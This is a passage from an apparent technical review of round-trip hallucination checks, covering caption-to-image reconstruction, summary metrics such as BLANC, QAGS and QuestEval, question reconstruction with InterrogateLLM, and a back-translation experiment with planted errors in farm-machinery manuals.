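The result depended on the comparator. With LPIPS in place of DreamSim, training lowered the CapsBench score of Qwen2-VL-2B from 69.7 to 64.1 and its MMHal score from 3.63 to 3.49, so a comparator that rewards structural likeness can evidently make captions worse. With CLIP, MMHal rose to 3.94, more than with DreamSim, but the captions covered fewer of the objects.

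There were also small losses on general tests of visual understanding. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gained the most on MMHal, lost 1.5 points on HallusionBench, another test of hallucination.

A related system, RICO, has GPT-4o compare the photograph with the drawing and rewrite the caption to remove the differences. Krestenitis and colleagues tested RICO-Flash, a captioning model trained on such rewrites. It scored higher than its starting model on CompreCap and CapsBench, but on CAPability, a broader test, the score fell from 70.5 to 68.8 because it did worse at counting and naming characters. CycleCap raised the same starting model's CAPability score to 73.0.

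### Why an unreliable score can still train a model

A single preference that is right 58.6% of the time is a poor basis for judging one caption, but training combines thousands of such preferences. Suppose a captioning model tends to add clocks to bedrooms, and 101 pairs of captions each yield a preference for or against this habit. If each preference is right with probability 0.586, independently of the others, the majority is right about 96% of the time.

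The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. If Stable Diffusion 3 tends to put clocks in bedrooms, more pairs won't help, because they all favor the same mistake. The gains from CyclePref (Bahng and colleagues' pairs) and CycleCap therefore show that the drawings carry useful information on average, but they don't measure what share of wrong captions a round trip would flag.

### Drawing a picture in the middle of an answer

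*DeGF*, from *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses the reconstruction while the model is answering and needs no training. The vision-language model writes a first answer, a text-to-image model draws it, and the vision-language model then writes the answer again. For each word, it computes one set of scores from the photograph and another from the drawing, then combines or contrasts the two sets depending on how much they differ.

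*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), which uses DeGF as a baseline, gives the contrast as:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score from photograph − α × score from drawing

In an invented example with α = 1, the model is choosing between "cat" and "cushion". From the photograph, "cat" scores 4 and "cushion" 3, so the model would wrongly write "cat". The first answer mentioned a cat, so the drawing contains one. From the drawing, "cat" scores 6 and "cushion" 3. The adjusted scores are 2 for "cat" and 3 for "cushion", so the model now writes "cushion".

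If the drawing had left out the cat, "cat" might have scored 4 from both pictures. Its adjusted score would then have stayed at 4, and the error would have remained. DeGF did better than earlier methods on six benchmarks, but these results are again averages over many answers. The method also has to draw a picture for every answer and run the captioning model twice for every word.

### Captioning a generated picture

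The check also works in the other direction. A captioning model describes a generated picture, and a comparator measures how well the description matches the prompt. This version is likely to miss details that captions usually leave out, as in the earlier example of the added lamp.

Bahng and colleagues used LLaVA 1.5 to write the captions and SBERT to compare the texts. The scores agreed with people's choices between two pictures 54.5% to 60.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. On GenAI-Bench, which has human ratings of how well pictures follow their prompts, the round trip ordered 52.5% of pairs correctly. VQAScore, a direct check in which a model judges whether the picture shows what the text describes, ordered 64.1% correctly.

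The researchers also show a false alarm from this version of the check. A picture matched its prompt, but LLaVA added something false to its description of the picture, so the check ranked the picture below a worse one.

Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 468,000 pairs of pictures ranked this way raised its score for color from 37.0 to 42.4 and its score for spatial relations from 11.5 to 16.6. Its score for drawing the right number of objects hardly changed, rising from 44.8 to 45.2. Training on human preferences raised that score only to 45.9, so they too were a weak signal for number.

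### What the drawing can hide

**Numbers and positions.** A caption may say three cats when the image shows two. If the text-to-image model draws two anyway, the check misses the error. The check can also raise a false alarm, if a caption correctly says three cats and the model draws four. Still, the drawings must contain some information about number, because CycleCap raised the 7B model's counting score on CAPability from 60.7 to 65.1. Its score for spatial relations rose from 69.1 to 71.3.

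**Negation and written text.** None of these experiments tests negation separately. Given the caption "There is no dog on the sofa", a text-to-image model may draw a dog because the caption contains the word. If the model garbles letters, a caption that misreads a shop sign might get the same score as a correct one. CAPability includes reading text, but Qwen2-VL-7B already scored 97% before training, which left little room to detect an effect.

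**Typical objects.** A text-to-image model given the caption "A dog on a sofa" may add a lamp because living rooms often have one. It could then produce the same drawing for "A dog on a sofa beside a lamp", and no comparator could tell which caption was right. Captioning models also seem prone to inventing typical objects. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) paired sentences from captions with unrelated pictures and measured the probability that Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. The false sentences had higher probabilities than the true ones, so they were, if anything, more typical.

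A small invented object, such as a cup in the background, changes few pixels and hardly changes what the picture is about. Bahng and colleagues note that DreamSim often favors pictures with similar foregrounds over those with similar backgrounds. Comparing regions, as ESREAL does, should help if the object detector can find the cup.

A score that compares whole pictures rewards both detail and accuracy, so detail can outweigh an error. A caption with ten correct details and one invented object may produce a closer drawing than a short caption with no mistakes. Bahng and colleagues saw signs of this when they used different scores to select the best of 250 captions. The captions they selected with CycleReward were more detailed but less accurate than those they selected with VQAScore.

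The reconstructor also accepts only a limited amount of text, and an invented detail past that limit can't affect the drawing. Bahng and colleagues restricted captions to 77 tokens because of the limit in Stable Diffusion 3. Kim and colleagues used additional software to let SDXL Turbo accept longer captions.

Text-to-image models now often learn from captions that other models wrote. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* that Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on captions by CogVLM. They had two other captioning models describe 400,000 pictures and used GPT-4o to check a sample of the captions. About 17% of the objects mentioned by one model and 20% of those mentioned by the other were not in the pictures. If a text-to-image model is often trained on captions that mention a lamp when the picture has none, it could learn to ignore the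 word, and a round trip would then miss a lamp that a caption invented. The paper shows that caption errors affect the pictures a model learns to draw, but it doesn't test a round trip.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, conclude that captioning and text-to-image models tend to show similar patterns of error. This is weaker evidence of shared bias than it may seem, because both kinds of model can be bad at counting without miscounting the same objects.

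### How good direct detectors are

HalDec-Bench measures how well current models can find errors in a caption when given both the image and the caption. People labeled about 104,000 sentences, which were either written by captioning models or given to text-to-image models as prompts, and marked 16,800 as wrong. These errors occurred naturally, unlike those inserted by GPT-4 to test ESREAL. The detectors rated each sentence from 0 to 100, and the researchers used these ratings to compute the AUC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

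| Detector | Average over eight captioning models | Captions by ShareGPT | Captions by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.8% | 85.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 85.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 4, 400B | 72.1% | 81.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 75.8% | 55.9% |
| BLIP | 52.6% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

Better captioning models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to find. About 27% of ShareGPT's sentences contained errors, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's. Models were also bad at detecting errors in their own captions, and Gemini 3 Pro reached only 54.2%, barely better than guessing. A direct check can therefore suffer from shared bias too, so the detector should be a different model from the one that wrote the captions.

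The detectors had particular trouble with numbers and with the direction objects face. They also rated sentences near the start of a caption as more accurate than later ones, regardless of whether the sentences were true. Text-to-image models also make mistakes with numbers, so adding a round trip to a direct check may not help much with miscounted objects.

Finding the exact wrong words is even harder. When Saito and colleagues gave detectors sentences known to contain an error, the best model located about 24% of the wrong passages on average. ESREAL penalizes individual words, but its 78% success rate was for whole captions, so it doesn't show that the penalties landed on the right words. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* relies on locating the wrong words, because a second module rewrites the caption using the words the detector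 flags.

ESREAL's 78% and Gemini 3 Pro's 79.8% are not comparable. ESREAL compared a correct caption with an altered version of the same caption, while Gemini 3 Pro had to rate sentences about different pictures on a common scale, and the errors in those sentences were often subtle. None of the detectors in HalDec-Bench uses a round trip, so there is no comparison of the two methods on the same natural errors.

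Indirect evidence suggests that direct checks now work better than the round trip. In the tests by Bahng and colleagues, the round trip and GPT-4o agreed with the caption datasets about equally often. On HalDec-Bench, GPT-4o is 14 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models probably do better still. Text-to-image models have also improved since ESREAL, CyclePref and CycleCap used SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, so their results may understate what a round trip could do today.

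Newer text-to-image models still make mistakes that would affect a round trip. Saito and colleagues generated 5,500 pictures from prompts with five such models and tested how well detectors could find mismatches between picture and prompt. As a detector, GPT-5 reached an AUC of 84.9% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 67% to 72% on pictures from newer OpenAI and Google models. In a round trip, the newer models might cause fewer false alarms, but a reviewer would find it harder to tell their mistakes from errors in the caption.

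## Summaries and answers: recovering the source or the question

A good summary leaves out most of its source, so a full reconstruction will differ from the original even if the summary is faithful. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) uses the terms of data compression to describe this as a trade-off between a summary's length and its unavoidable difference from the text.

Researchers have found three ways around the problem. They measure how much a summary helps a model guess the article, ask questions about the summary and look for the answers in the article, or reconstruct only the question a model was answering.

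The methods differ in whether they measure coverage or support. *Coverage* is how much of the source's important content the summary includes. *Support*, which is the main concern of a faithfulness check, is how much of the summary's content the source backs up.

An invented example shows the difference. The source reads: "Engineers have closed the Alder Bridge after finding cracks in two of its pillars. The council expects repairs to take six weeks. Until then, buses will cross the river at Mill Lane." The summary reads: "The Alder Bridge closed on March 3 because of cracks and needs six weeks of repairs." The summary has good coverage, since it omits only the buses, but the source doesn't support the date.

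### Guessing the article's hidden words

Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, as the reconstructor. Their program hides every sixth word of a sentence, then shifts the pattern until every word of four or more letters has had its turn. BERT guesses the hidden words twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of periods of the same length. The score is:

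BLANC = (correct guesses with summary − correct guesses with periods) / hidden words

The bridge article has 22 words of four or more letters. Suppose BERT correctly predicts six of them without the summary, such as "have" and "will". The summary contains six others: "closed", "Alder", "Bridge", "cracks", "repairs" and "weeks". If BERT also predicts those correctly when given the summary, the score is (12 − 6) / 22, or 0.27.

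| Summary | Correct guesses | BLANC |
|---|---|---|
| With the invented date | 12 | 0.27 |
| The same without the date | 12 | 0.27 |
| "The Alder Bridge has closed because of cracks." | 10 | 0.18 |

The invented date does not lower the score here, because the article contains no date for BERT to predict incorrectly. The last summary is entirely faithful but scores lower than the one with the error, because it covers less of the article.

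Results on real summaries are similar. For *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and colleagues, 2020), three annotators marked 65 factual errors in 300 machine-written news summaries. BLANC's Spearman correlation with the number of error marks was only −0.14. The researchers also swapped names and other entities in 3,000 summaries written by people. After the swaps, the score fell for 56% of the Daily Mail summaries but rose for 32%. For CNN summaries, the figures were 50% and 37%.

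BLANC did better as a measure of overall quality. Ten annotators rated 555 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and BLANC scores matched their average ratings about as well as the less consistent annotators' ratings matched those of their colleagues. But BLANC scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the summary's length relative to the article, compared with 0.31 for the human ratings. Much of a summary's BLANC score therefore reflects how much of the article it contains.

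Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the count of correct guesses with a measure of surprise. The game dates from 1998, when Eduard Hovy and Chin-Yew Lin had people guess a document letter by letter. One person could see the document, one only a summary, and one nothing, and the last of these sometimes needed more than three hours. Egan and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, do the guessing. If p(D) is the probability the model gives to document D, its surprise is I(D) = −log p(D). The score for a summary S is:

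Shannon Score = (I(D) − I(D|S)) / (I(D) − I(D|D))

I(D|S) is the surprise that remains after reading the summary, and I(D|D) is the surprise that remains after reading the document itself. A useless summary scores about 0, and the whole document scores 1. In a sample of 100 news articles, no human-written summary scored above 0.4.

One of the paper's examples is an article about a gray whale's record migration. GPT-2's surprisal on the article was 580 with no context and 52 with the article itself as context. An accurate summary lowered it from 580 to 482, for a score of 0.19. A nonsensical summary, in which a humpback tells mammals that Baja was a website, lowered it to 540, for a score of 0.08. The nonsensical summary contains no true statements, but it scored about 40% as high as the accurate one because it used words from the article.

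The Shannon Score still ranked summarization systems fairly well for factual consistency. On SummEval, a set of 1,700 summaries from 17 systems with expert ratings, its Kendall correlation with the consistency ratings was 0.63. The average length of the passages a system copied from the article correlated with those ratings slightly more strongly, at 0.65. Systems that copy a lot make fewer errors, and their summaries also make the article easier to guess, so the Shannon Score may be ranking systems partly by how much they copy. Vasilyev and colleagues dealt with copying in BLANC by adding a rule that stops a copied sentence from helping BERT guess the original, but they used it in only one experiment.

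### What the reconstructor already knows

A language model can predict much of an article without a summary if its training data covered the topic. Both methods correct for part of this by subtracting how well the model predicts the article without the summary. The empty instruction serves the same purpose in the code experiments. The correction seems to work when the model changes. Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted the SummEval articles better, but the improvement was about the same with and without the summary, so the subtraction removed most of it.

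Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the help a summary gives just by identifying the topic. Suppose the source is a long article about Apollo 11 and the summary is just "This article is about the first Moon landing." With periods in place of the summary, a model looking at one sentence may have too little context to guess "Armstrong". With the summary, it can guess the name, so the summary gets credit for a name it doesn't contain. Egan and colleagues observed a mild form of this in the whale example, where "Pacific" became easier to guess after the accurate summary, which mentions Russia and Mexico but not the ocean. A stricter baseline would use the article's headline instead of periods, so that only content beyond the topic would count.

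Memory can also hide errors, as in the leap-year example. If the summary puts the Moon landing in 1968, a model may still fill in 1969, and the subtraction can't reveal the summary's error because the guess is correct.

Predicting the summary from the source tests support better than predicting the source from the summary. *VIBE* (2025), a method for grading text summaries of videos, hides words in the summary and measures how much the video helps a model recover them. In the bridge example, the article would help with "cracks" but not with "March 3". VIBE scores usefulness separately, by comparing how well a model does a task from a partly hidden video with and without the summary. The test of support is not a round trip, because the model receives the source and part of the output together.

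More recent work has mostly focused on coverage. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize the record of an AI agent's past work. The training hides blocks of the record and tests whether a reconstructor can recover them from the summary and the remaining text. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) estimates how much information a whole collection of summaries shares with its source texts, to choose between summarization models. Because the estimate covers the whole collection, it can't identify a single error, such as a wrong date.

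*MaxIM* (2026) proves that the problem gets worse when the summary only has to help predict a later result rather than the source. A model can then succeed by inventing plausible text that correlates with the result, so the paper adds a second objective that ties each summary to its source.

### Asking the article about the summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. It picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and one model writes questions whose answers are those phrases. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The comparator scores the word overlap between the two answers from 0 to 1 and averages the scores over about 20 questions.

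For the bridge, four of the questions might be:

| Question | Answer from summary | Answer from article | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What closed? | Alder Bridge | Alder Bridge | 1 |
| When did the bridge close? | March 3 | no answer | 0 |
| Why did the bridge close? | cracks | cracks in two of its pillars | 0.29 |
| How long will repairs take? | six weeks | six weeks | 1 |

QAGS catches the date error because it checks what the summary says against the article. Readers can identify the error from the list but not from the average of 0.57. The third question is a partial false alarm, since both answers are right and differ only in length.

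Checking a summary with question answering is halfway between a round trip and a direct check. The answering model reads the article and reconstructs small pieces of the summary, rather than reconstructing the whole article. Memory is less likely to interfere because the model has to pick its answers out of the text. The check can still miss errors that no question covers. For example, questions about names and nouns could miss a change from "must" to "should" in a safety manual.

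Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on summaries that annotators had checked sentence by sentence. On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its Pearson correlation with the human judgments was 0.55, nearly twice that of the best word-overlap score. On 239 one-sentence summaries of articles from XSUM, another news dataset, the correlation was 0.17. XSUM summaries use less of the article's wording, which makes it harder to match answers.

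The researchers also read 400 sets of questions and answers from XSUM. The model answered wrongly from the article in 32.5% of them and from the summary in 1.75%. In another 8%, both answers were right but worded too differently to match. Most mismatches of these kinds would be false alarms. About 8% of the questions had no answer in the article, usually because the summary had invented something, the error the method is designed to catch.

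Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions in the other direction. Their method also draws questions from the article, gives more weight to those that a typical summary would answer, and tests whether the summary contains an answer. They measured how well each set of questions agreed with the expert ratings in SummEval, this time for individual summaries:

| Questions drawn from | Factual consistency | Relevance |
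|---|---|---|
| the summary | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| the article | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| both | 0.420 | 0.392 |

These Pearson correlations clearly distinguish support from coverage. Scores based on questions from the summary correlate better with ratings of consistency, while scores based on questions from the article correlate better with ratings of relevance, meaning whether the summary includes the important content. The combined score has the highest average correlation across all the qualities that the experts rated. However, someone who only wants to find unsupported content should leave out the questions from the article, because they only test whether the summary contains some answer, so a wrong date would count as coverage of the right one.

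The same table includes a new implementation of QAGS, whose correlation with consistency was 0.20. QAGS had reached 0.55 on Wang and colleagues' summaries, so results like these depend heavily on the test set and on the models used to generate and answer the questions.

Question-based checks are still in use. *PlainQAFact* (2025) adapts them to medical summaries for the general public, which often explain terms that the original article does not. A correct explanation of "hypertension" would fail a check against such an article, so the method also retrieves outside medical knowledge. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for languages with few resources, uses QAGS and QuestEval for evaluation.

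### Recovering the question from the answer

When a model answers a question from memory, there is no article to compare the answer with, so InterrogateLLM treats the question as the source. A reconstructor receives the answer and a few examples of turning answers into questions, and writes five questions that could have led to the answer. If their average similarity to the real question is too low, the method flags the answer.

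This check differs from the others because a question doesn't contain its own answer. Suppose a model makes up a cast for an obscure film. A reconstructor that recognizes the actors may name a different film, so the reconstructed question won't match the original. Only the reconstructor's memory, which is a nuisance in BLANC, can expose an error here.

In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions about film casts, book authors and publication dates, and capital cities. The table shows the AUC for films, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. SelfCheckGPT, the comparison method, asks the original question several times and checks whether the answers agree.

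| Model that answered | Same model reconstructs | Three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

SelfCheckGPT often failed because the model repeated the same mistake every time. Reconstructing the question sometimes failed for a similar reason. A model would invent an answer and then recover the original question from it. Using three models to reconstruct the question helped with the two Llama models, and not just because it produced more reconstructions. In a separate experiment on films, one reconstruction from each of the three models did about as well as five from the best single model.

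The labels for these tests came from a database and don't separate errors from omissions. For films, Yehuda and colleagues divided the number of actors on both the model's list and the database's by the number on either list, and counted anything below 80% as a hallucination. If a film has ten actors and the model names all ten plus an invented one, the answer scores 10/11, or 91%, and counts as correct. If it names only five, all of them real, the answer scores 50% and counts as a hallucination. The method's scores are therefore little evidence of whether it catches small inventions. Yehuda and colleagues did notice that the reconstructor could still identify a film when the cast included one extra actor, so the check missed the error.

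The check would probably miss the invented date in the same way. If the question was "Why has the Alder Bridge closed?" and the model gave the summary as its answer, the reconstructor would write something like "Why did the Alder Bridge close?" whether or not the summary included the date. If the question was "When did the Alder Bridge close?" and the answer was only "March 3", the reconstructor couldn't recover the question, so the check would flag the answer even if the date was right.

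### Reverse validation

Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, used a similar idea for whole passages. They had ChatGPT write short encyclopedia entries about 300 subjects. Annotators checked every claim against Wikipedia and, where necessary, other websites, and found errors in 78 entries. In reverse validation, ChatGPT turns an entry into a list of features without the subject's name, then tries to name the subject from the list. The entry passes if the name matches and the model reports that the subject fits more than 90% of the features.

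According to these labels, the check flagged 60 of the 78 faulty entries (77%) and 65 of the 222 correct ones (29%). Of the 175 entries that passed, 18 were wrong, so a pass lowered the chance of an error from 26% to about 10%. More than half of the flags were false alarms.

Many false alarms came from a comparator that required an exact name match. It rejected "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria" for Maximilian II Emanuel and "Jordan" for the history of Jordan. Using a language model to compare the names instead reduced false alarms, but the check also caught far fewer errors.

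The check did worst on well-known subjects, where it caught 9 of 14 faulty entries and 20 of its 29 flags were wrong. It missed an entry that gave the National Hockey League 31 teams, although a 32nd had joined in 2021. ChatGPT wrote and checked the entry with the same outdated knowledge, which is a shared bias. But a checker with newer knowledge might also have missed the error, because the rest of the entry still identified the league.

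With Llama 2 7B as the reconstructor, the check caught 70 of the 78 faulty entries but also flagged 132 of the 222 correct ones. The smaller model had less information about the subjects and often failed to name them even from a correct description. Using a different reconstructor reduces shared bias only if that model also has enough information to do the task.

Yang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT directly whether each entry contained false information, and it flagged none of the 300. This result is weak evidence about direct checks in general, because ChatGPT was checking its own writing without a source, and it is a 2023 model.

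By 2026, researchers were using question reconstruction mainly as a baseline. *CHORD* (2026) and *AURORA* (2026), two newer hallucination detectors, both compare themselves with InterrogateLLM, among other methods. InterrogateLLM was designed mainly for factual questions, so *CHORD* had to adapt it for other kinds of task, and acknowledges that the adapted version may not represent the method fairly.

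### Direct checks and human-labeled errors

When there is a source document, a model can read it alongside the summary. In a 2020 test, this worked no better than asking questions. Wang and colleagues took 373 article sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. QAGS, which asks questions, scored the correct one higher 72.1% of the time. FactCC, a model trained to check a statement against a text, did so 70.0% of the time, a difference of about eight pairs.

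Direct checks have since improved with the language models behind them. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models are often the most reliable judges in studies that compare several methods, though they tend to be too lenient. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on labeled summaries (the average of the share of faulty summaries it flagged and the share of good ones it passed). Combining several models did not improve on o3-mini alone.

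The best-known public comparison is LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a checker can tell if a document supports a claim. *GauntletScore* (2026) scores 79.5 on it, matching the best published system. Checkers still make many errors on news summaries. On the part of the test with full-length CNN and Daily Mail articles, the six systems with the highest overall averages score 63.9 to 67.8, and the best score by any system is 76.5. Better checks would be useful because the newest models from four leading companies still had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on one summarization test in October 2026.

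None of these results compares BLANC, QAGS or InterrogateLLM with a current direct checker on the same errors. A correlation of 0.55 and a balanced accuracy of 84% measure different things on different summaries. A modern language model would probably ask and answer questions much better than the 2020 models did, so the old scores understate what QAGS could do now.

Benchmarks with human labels can measure how many real errors a check catches and how many good outputs it flags, as long as they include both good and bad outputs. Yang and colleagues also tested reverse validation on 200 GPT-3 biographies in which every passage had an error. The method flagged up to 74% of them, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

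The labels are less certain than they look. In the BLANC study, an average of just over one of the three annotators had noticed each error before they compared notes, so all three probably missed some errors. In XSUM, many summaries contained first names and other facts that weren't in the article. Wang and colleagues added the original human-written summary to the article so that people and QAGS could check such facts, which meant that a claim could count as supported even if the article itself didn't support it.

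*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) builds new test sets from several benchmarks by correcting mislabeled examples and moving ambiguous ones into a separate set. When a checker disagrees with a label, the label may therefore be wrong.

A check's benchmark score also may not hold for other kinds of errors or for text from other models. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact mostly require finding one relevant passage, so a good score is weaker evidence that a check can handle claims that combine several parts of a document. *Verify with Caution* (2025) finds that automatic checks misjudge the accuracy of different summarization systems by different amounts, so they can rank the systems incorrectly.

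Old benchmarks can also make round-trip checks look more reliable than they would on new articles. The CNN and Daily Mail articles have been public for more than a decade, so a current model may have seen them in training. When reconstructing an article, it could then recover details that the summary never mentioned.

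## Planted errors: when the reconstructor has learned the same habits

Planted errors are the most direct way to measure how many errors a reconstructor hides, because the experimenter knows where each one is and how it should appear in the reconstruction. When Oksanen changed 30 hours to 300 in a Finnish maintenance instruction, a faithful back-translation had to keep the 300.

### The INVAR-Agri experiment

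Oksanen used 12 operator manuals from the Kverneland Group, which makes farm machinery. Ten supplied training material, and the other two, for a rotary rake and a seed drill, supplied the test sentences. The English version served as the source, and the published translations in 24 languages served as the output. Each of the 5,332 test items contains one planted error.

| Type of error | Number planted | Example, shown in English |
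|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,094 | after 30 hours → after 300 hours |
| Unit | 383 | 85 Nm → 85 N |
| Opposite word | 1,098 | switch off the drive → switch on the drive |
| Weakened obligation | 756 | must → should |
| Removed negation | 988 | must not be connected → may be connected |
| Removed condition | 1,013 | lubricate after cleaning → lubricate |

Simple rules changed the numbers and units. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, made the other changes. Clef, a model built to choose between fixed answers, rejected those that didn't seem to have the intended effect. Claude Opus 5.5 later checked 192 of the accepted changes in 16 of the languages and judged seven invalid.

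Oksanen used EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model for European languages, as both the back-translator and the direct checker, and tested it in each role before and after *fine-tuning* (further training) on the ten manuals. The back-translator trained on 198,030 pairs of translated and English text. The checker trained on 17,295 examples, about half of which contained planted errors. A different model planted those errors, so the checker couldn't do well just by recognizing Gemma's habits.

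### Better translations, fewer visible errors

The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each method detected before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs. For back-translation, a program received each planted error and searched the English text for it.

| | Back-translation | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 97 → 93 | 26 → 85 |
| Unit | 100 → 88 | 15 → 62 |
| Opposite word | 70 → 60 | 17 → 93 |
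| Weakened obligation | 94 → 30 | 20 → 96 |
| Removed negation | 85 → 66 | 28 → 98 |
| All five types | 87 → 67 | 22 → 90 |
| Alerts on unaltered translations | 24 → 17 | 19 → 3 |
| False alarms on harmless edits | 26 → 32 | 32 → 13 |

The table leaves out removed conditions because the results for back-translation were unreliable. Oksanen could see that the condition was missing in all 19 back-translations he checked by hand, but the automatic decision matched his judgment in only 42% of them.

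Fine-tuning improved the direct check but made the round trip worse at catching errors, most of all weakened obligations. In one test sentence, the English manual requires the operator to collect used oil and dispose of it. The altered Estonian version only recommends this, with "should" in place of "must". The fine-tuned back-translator returned "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company", so a reviewer who reads only English would not notice that the obligation had been weakened.

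Before fine-tuning, the back-translator hid 3% of the weakened obligations. Afterward it hid 62% and garbled another 8%. Across all five types of error, the share hidden rose from about 5% to 23%. If garbled sentences had counted as detections, the detection rate would therefore have fallen from 95% to 77%.

The usual measures of translation quality did not reveal the problem. COMET, which scores a translation using its source and a reference translation, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. A manufacturer selecting its back-translator by this score would have picked the version that hid more errors. Most of the improvement came from sentences close to the training text. On new text, COMET rose only from 76.9 to 77.6, and the share of back-translations that Clef judged to have the same meaning as the English fell from 80.5% to 67.8%.

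The damage was also missed when a model, Clef, replaced the program in comparing the English versions. Clef usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent, and detection appeared to rise by 4 points after fine-tuning. Oksanen also judged 117 back-translations without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The weakened obligation was visible in nine of nine back-translations from the original model and in none of nine from the fine-tuned one.

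### Memorized sentences and learned conventions

Oksanen proposes two causes. The back-translator may have memorized English sentences, since each was the right answer for about 20 translations. Manufacturers also reuse text, and 69% of the text units in one test manual and 42% in the other appear word for word in the training manuals. In sentences close to the training text, the fine-tuned model hid 71% to 73% of the weakened obligations, compared with 37% to 49% in new text. Longer training made the problem worse, and an overtrained version detected only 17% of weakened obligations.

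Memorized sentences can't easily explain why the model hid errors in new text, where the original model had hidden only 3% of them. The other proposed cause is that the model learned how English manuals usually phrase instructions. Where English has "must be checked", many languages use a plain command. In 40% of the training pairs whose English version contains an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation would not contain one. The model could therefore learn to write "must" regardless of the wording in the other language. This habit is useful for translating manuals into natural English, but it makes the model unreliable as a reconstructor.

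The direct checker started from the same model and learned from the same manuals, yet after fine-tuning it detected 93% of the errors in exactly copied sentences. Its training rewarded reporting a difference, while the back-translator's training rewarded producing the expected English. This is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but the experiment can't prove it because only the checker was trained on planted errors and a filtered set of correct translations.

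The experiment also shows that a reconstructor can hide errors without sharing a bias with the generator. The errors came from simple rules and from Gemma 4, which was not used for the back-translation. To hide them, the reconstructor only needed to predict the likely source text.

### How far the results apply

The experiment used one model, which is very small by current standards, and manuals from one manufacturer. The planted errors were short and occurred one at a time. Some were absurd; for example, removing a negation from one warning produced an instruction to transport people on the machine. A reviewer or model might catch such an error more easily than a translator's real mistake.

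No reviewers took part either. The program was given the word to look for, which an engineer would have to notice unprompted in a long manual. The detection rates for back-translation, even those from before fine-tuning, may therefore be higher than reviewers would achieve in practice.

The direct checker's results are also weaker on real text. Oksanen ran the fine-tuned checker on 500 unaltered Finnish text units, and it flagged 20. Only one alert identified a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". In ten of the false alerts, the checker treated "tulee", a normal Finnish way to state an obligation, as "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same restriction differently.

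Oksanen also examined 20 units that the checker had not flagged. One contained an added word, and another didn't match its English text because of an error in preparing the data. If that sample were typical, the checker would have missed about 24 added words or similar differences in the 480 unflagged units, far more than the one it found. One case is too few for a firm estimate, but it shows why a 90% detection rate on planted errors is weak evidence of how a check performs on a published manual.

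The checker also missed some errors unlike those in its training. It detected most numbers that were ten times too large but only 4% to 55% of those that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never detected a change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N", a unit of force.

### Do general models hide fewer errors?

These results seem to contradict Skorobogat and colleagues, who concluded from stable rankings and manual inspection that current models mostly reproduce errors instead of repairing them. Both findings can be true if repairs become common when the text is familiar. EuroLLM also reproduced 94% of the weakened obligations before fine-tuning. Skorobogat and colleagues assembled a new set of texts to keep out passages the models had already seen, while the farm manuals repeat much of the training material.

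Skorobogat and colleagues credit the instruction to translate faithfully, but that explanation is harder to accept as a general rule. Both before and after fine-tuning, Oksanen told the back-translator to keep every negation and warning word and not to correct the content, but the fine-tuned model restored "must" anyway.

General-purpose translators also lose some errors. In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) had GPT-4o plant errors in translations of COVID-19 information into five languages, then translated the results back into English with Google Translate. GPT-4 judged the error still identifiable in 88% of meaning-changing additions, 87% of omissions, and 90% of reversals such as "pain" becoming "pleasure". The other 10% to 13% were lost even though nobody had tuned the translator on these texts. GPT-4 saw both the correct and altered translations, so it had a much easier task than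 a user with only the English.

Even when an error appears in the back-translation, the comparator can miss it. AskQE generates questions from the source and compares the answers found in the source with those found in the back-translation. Average answer overlap was 0.48 for reversals and 0.75 for omissions, compared with 0.84 for harmless spelling mistakes. For additions that changed the meaning, it was 0.81, the same as for harmless additions. Because the questions came from the source, they rarely covered anything the translation had added.

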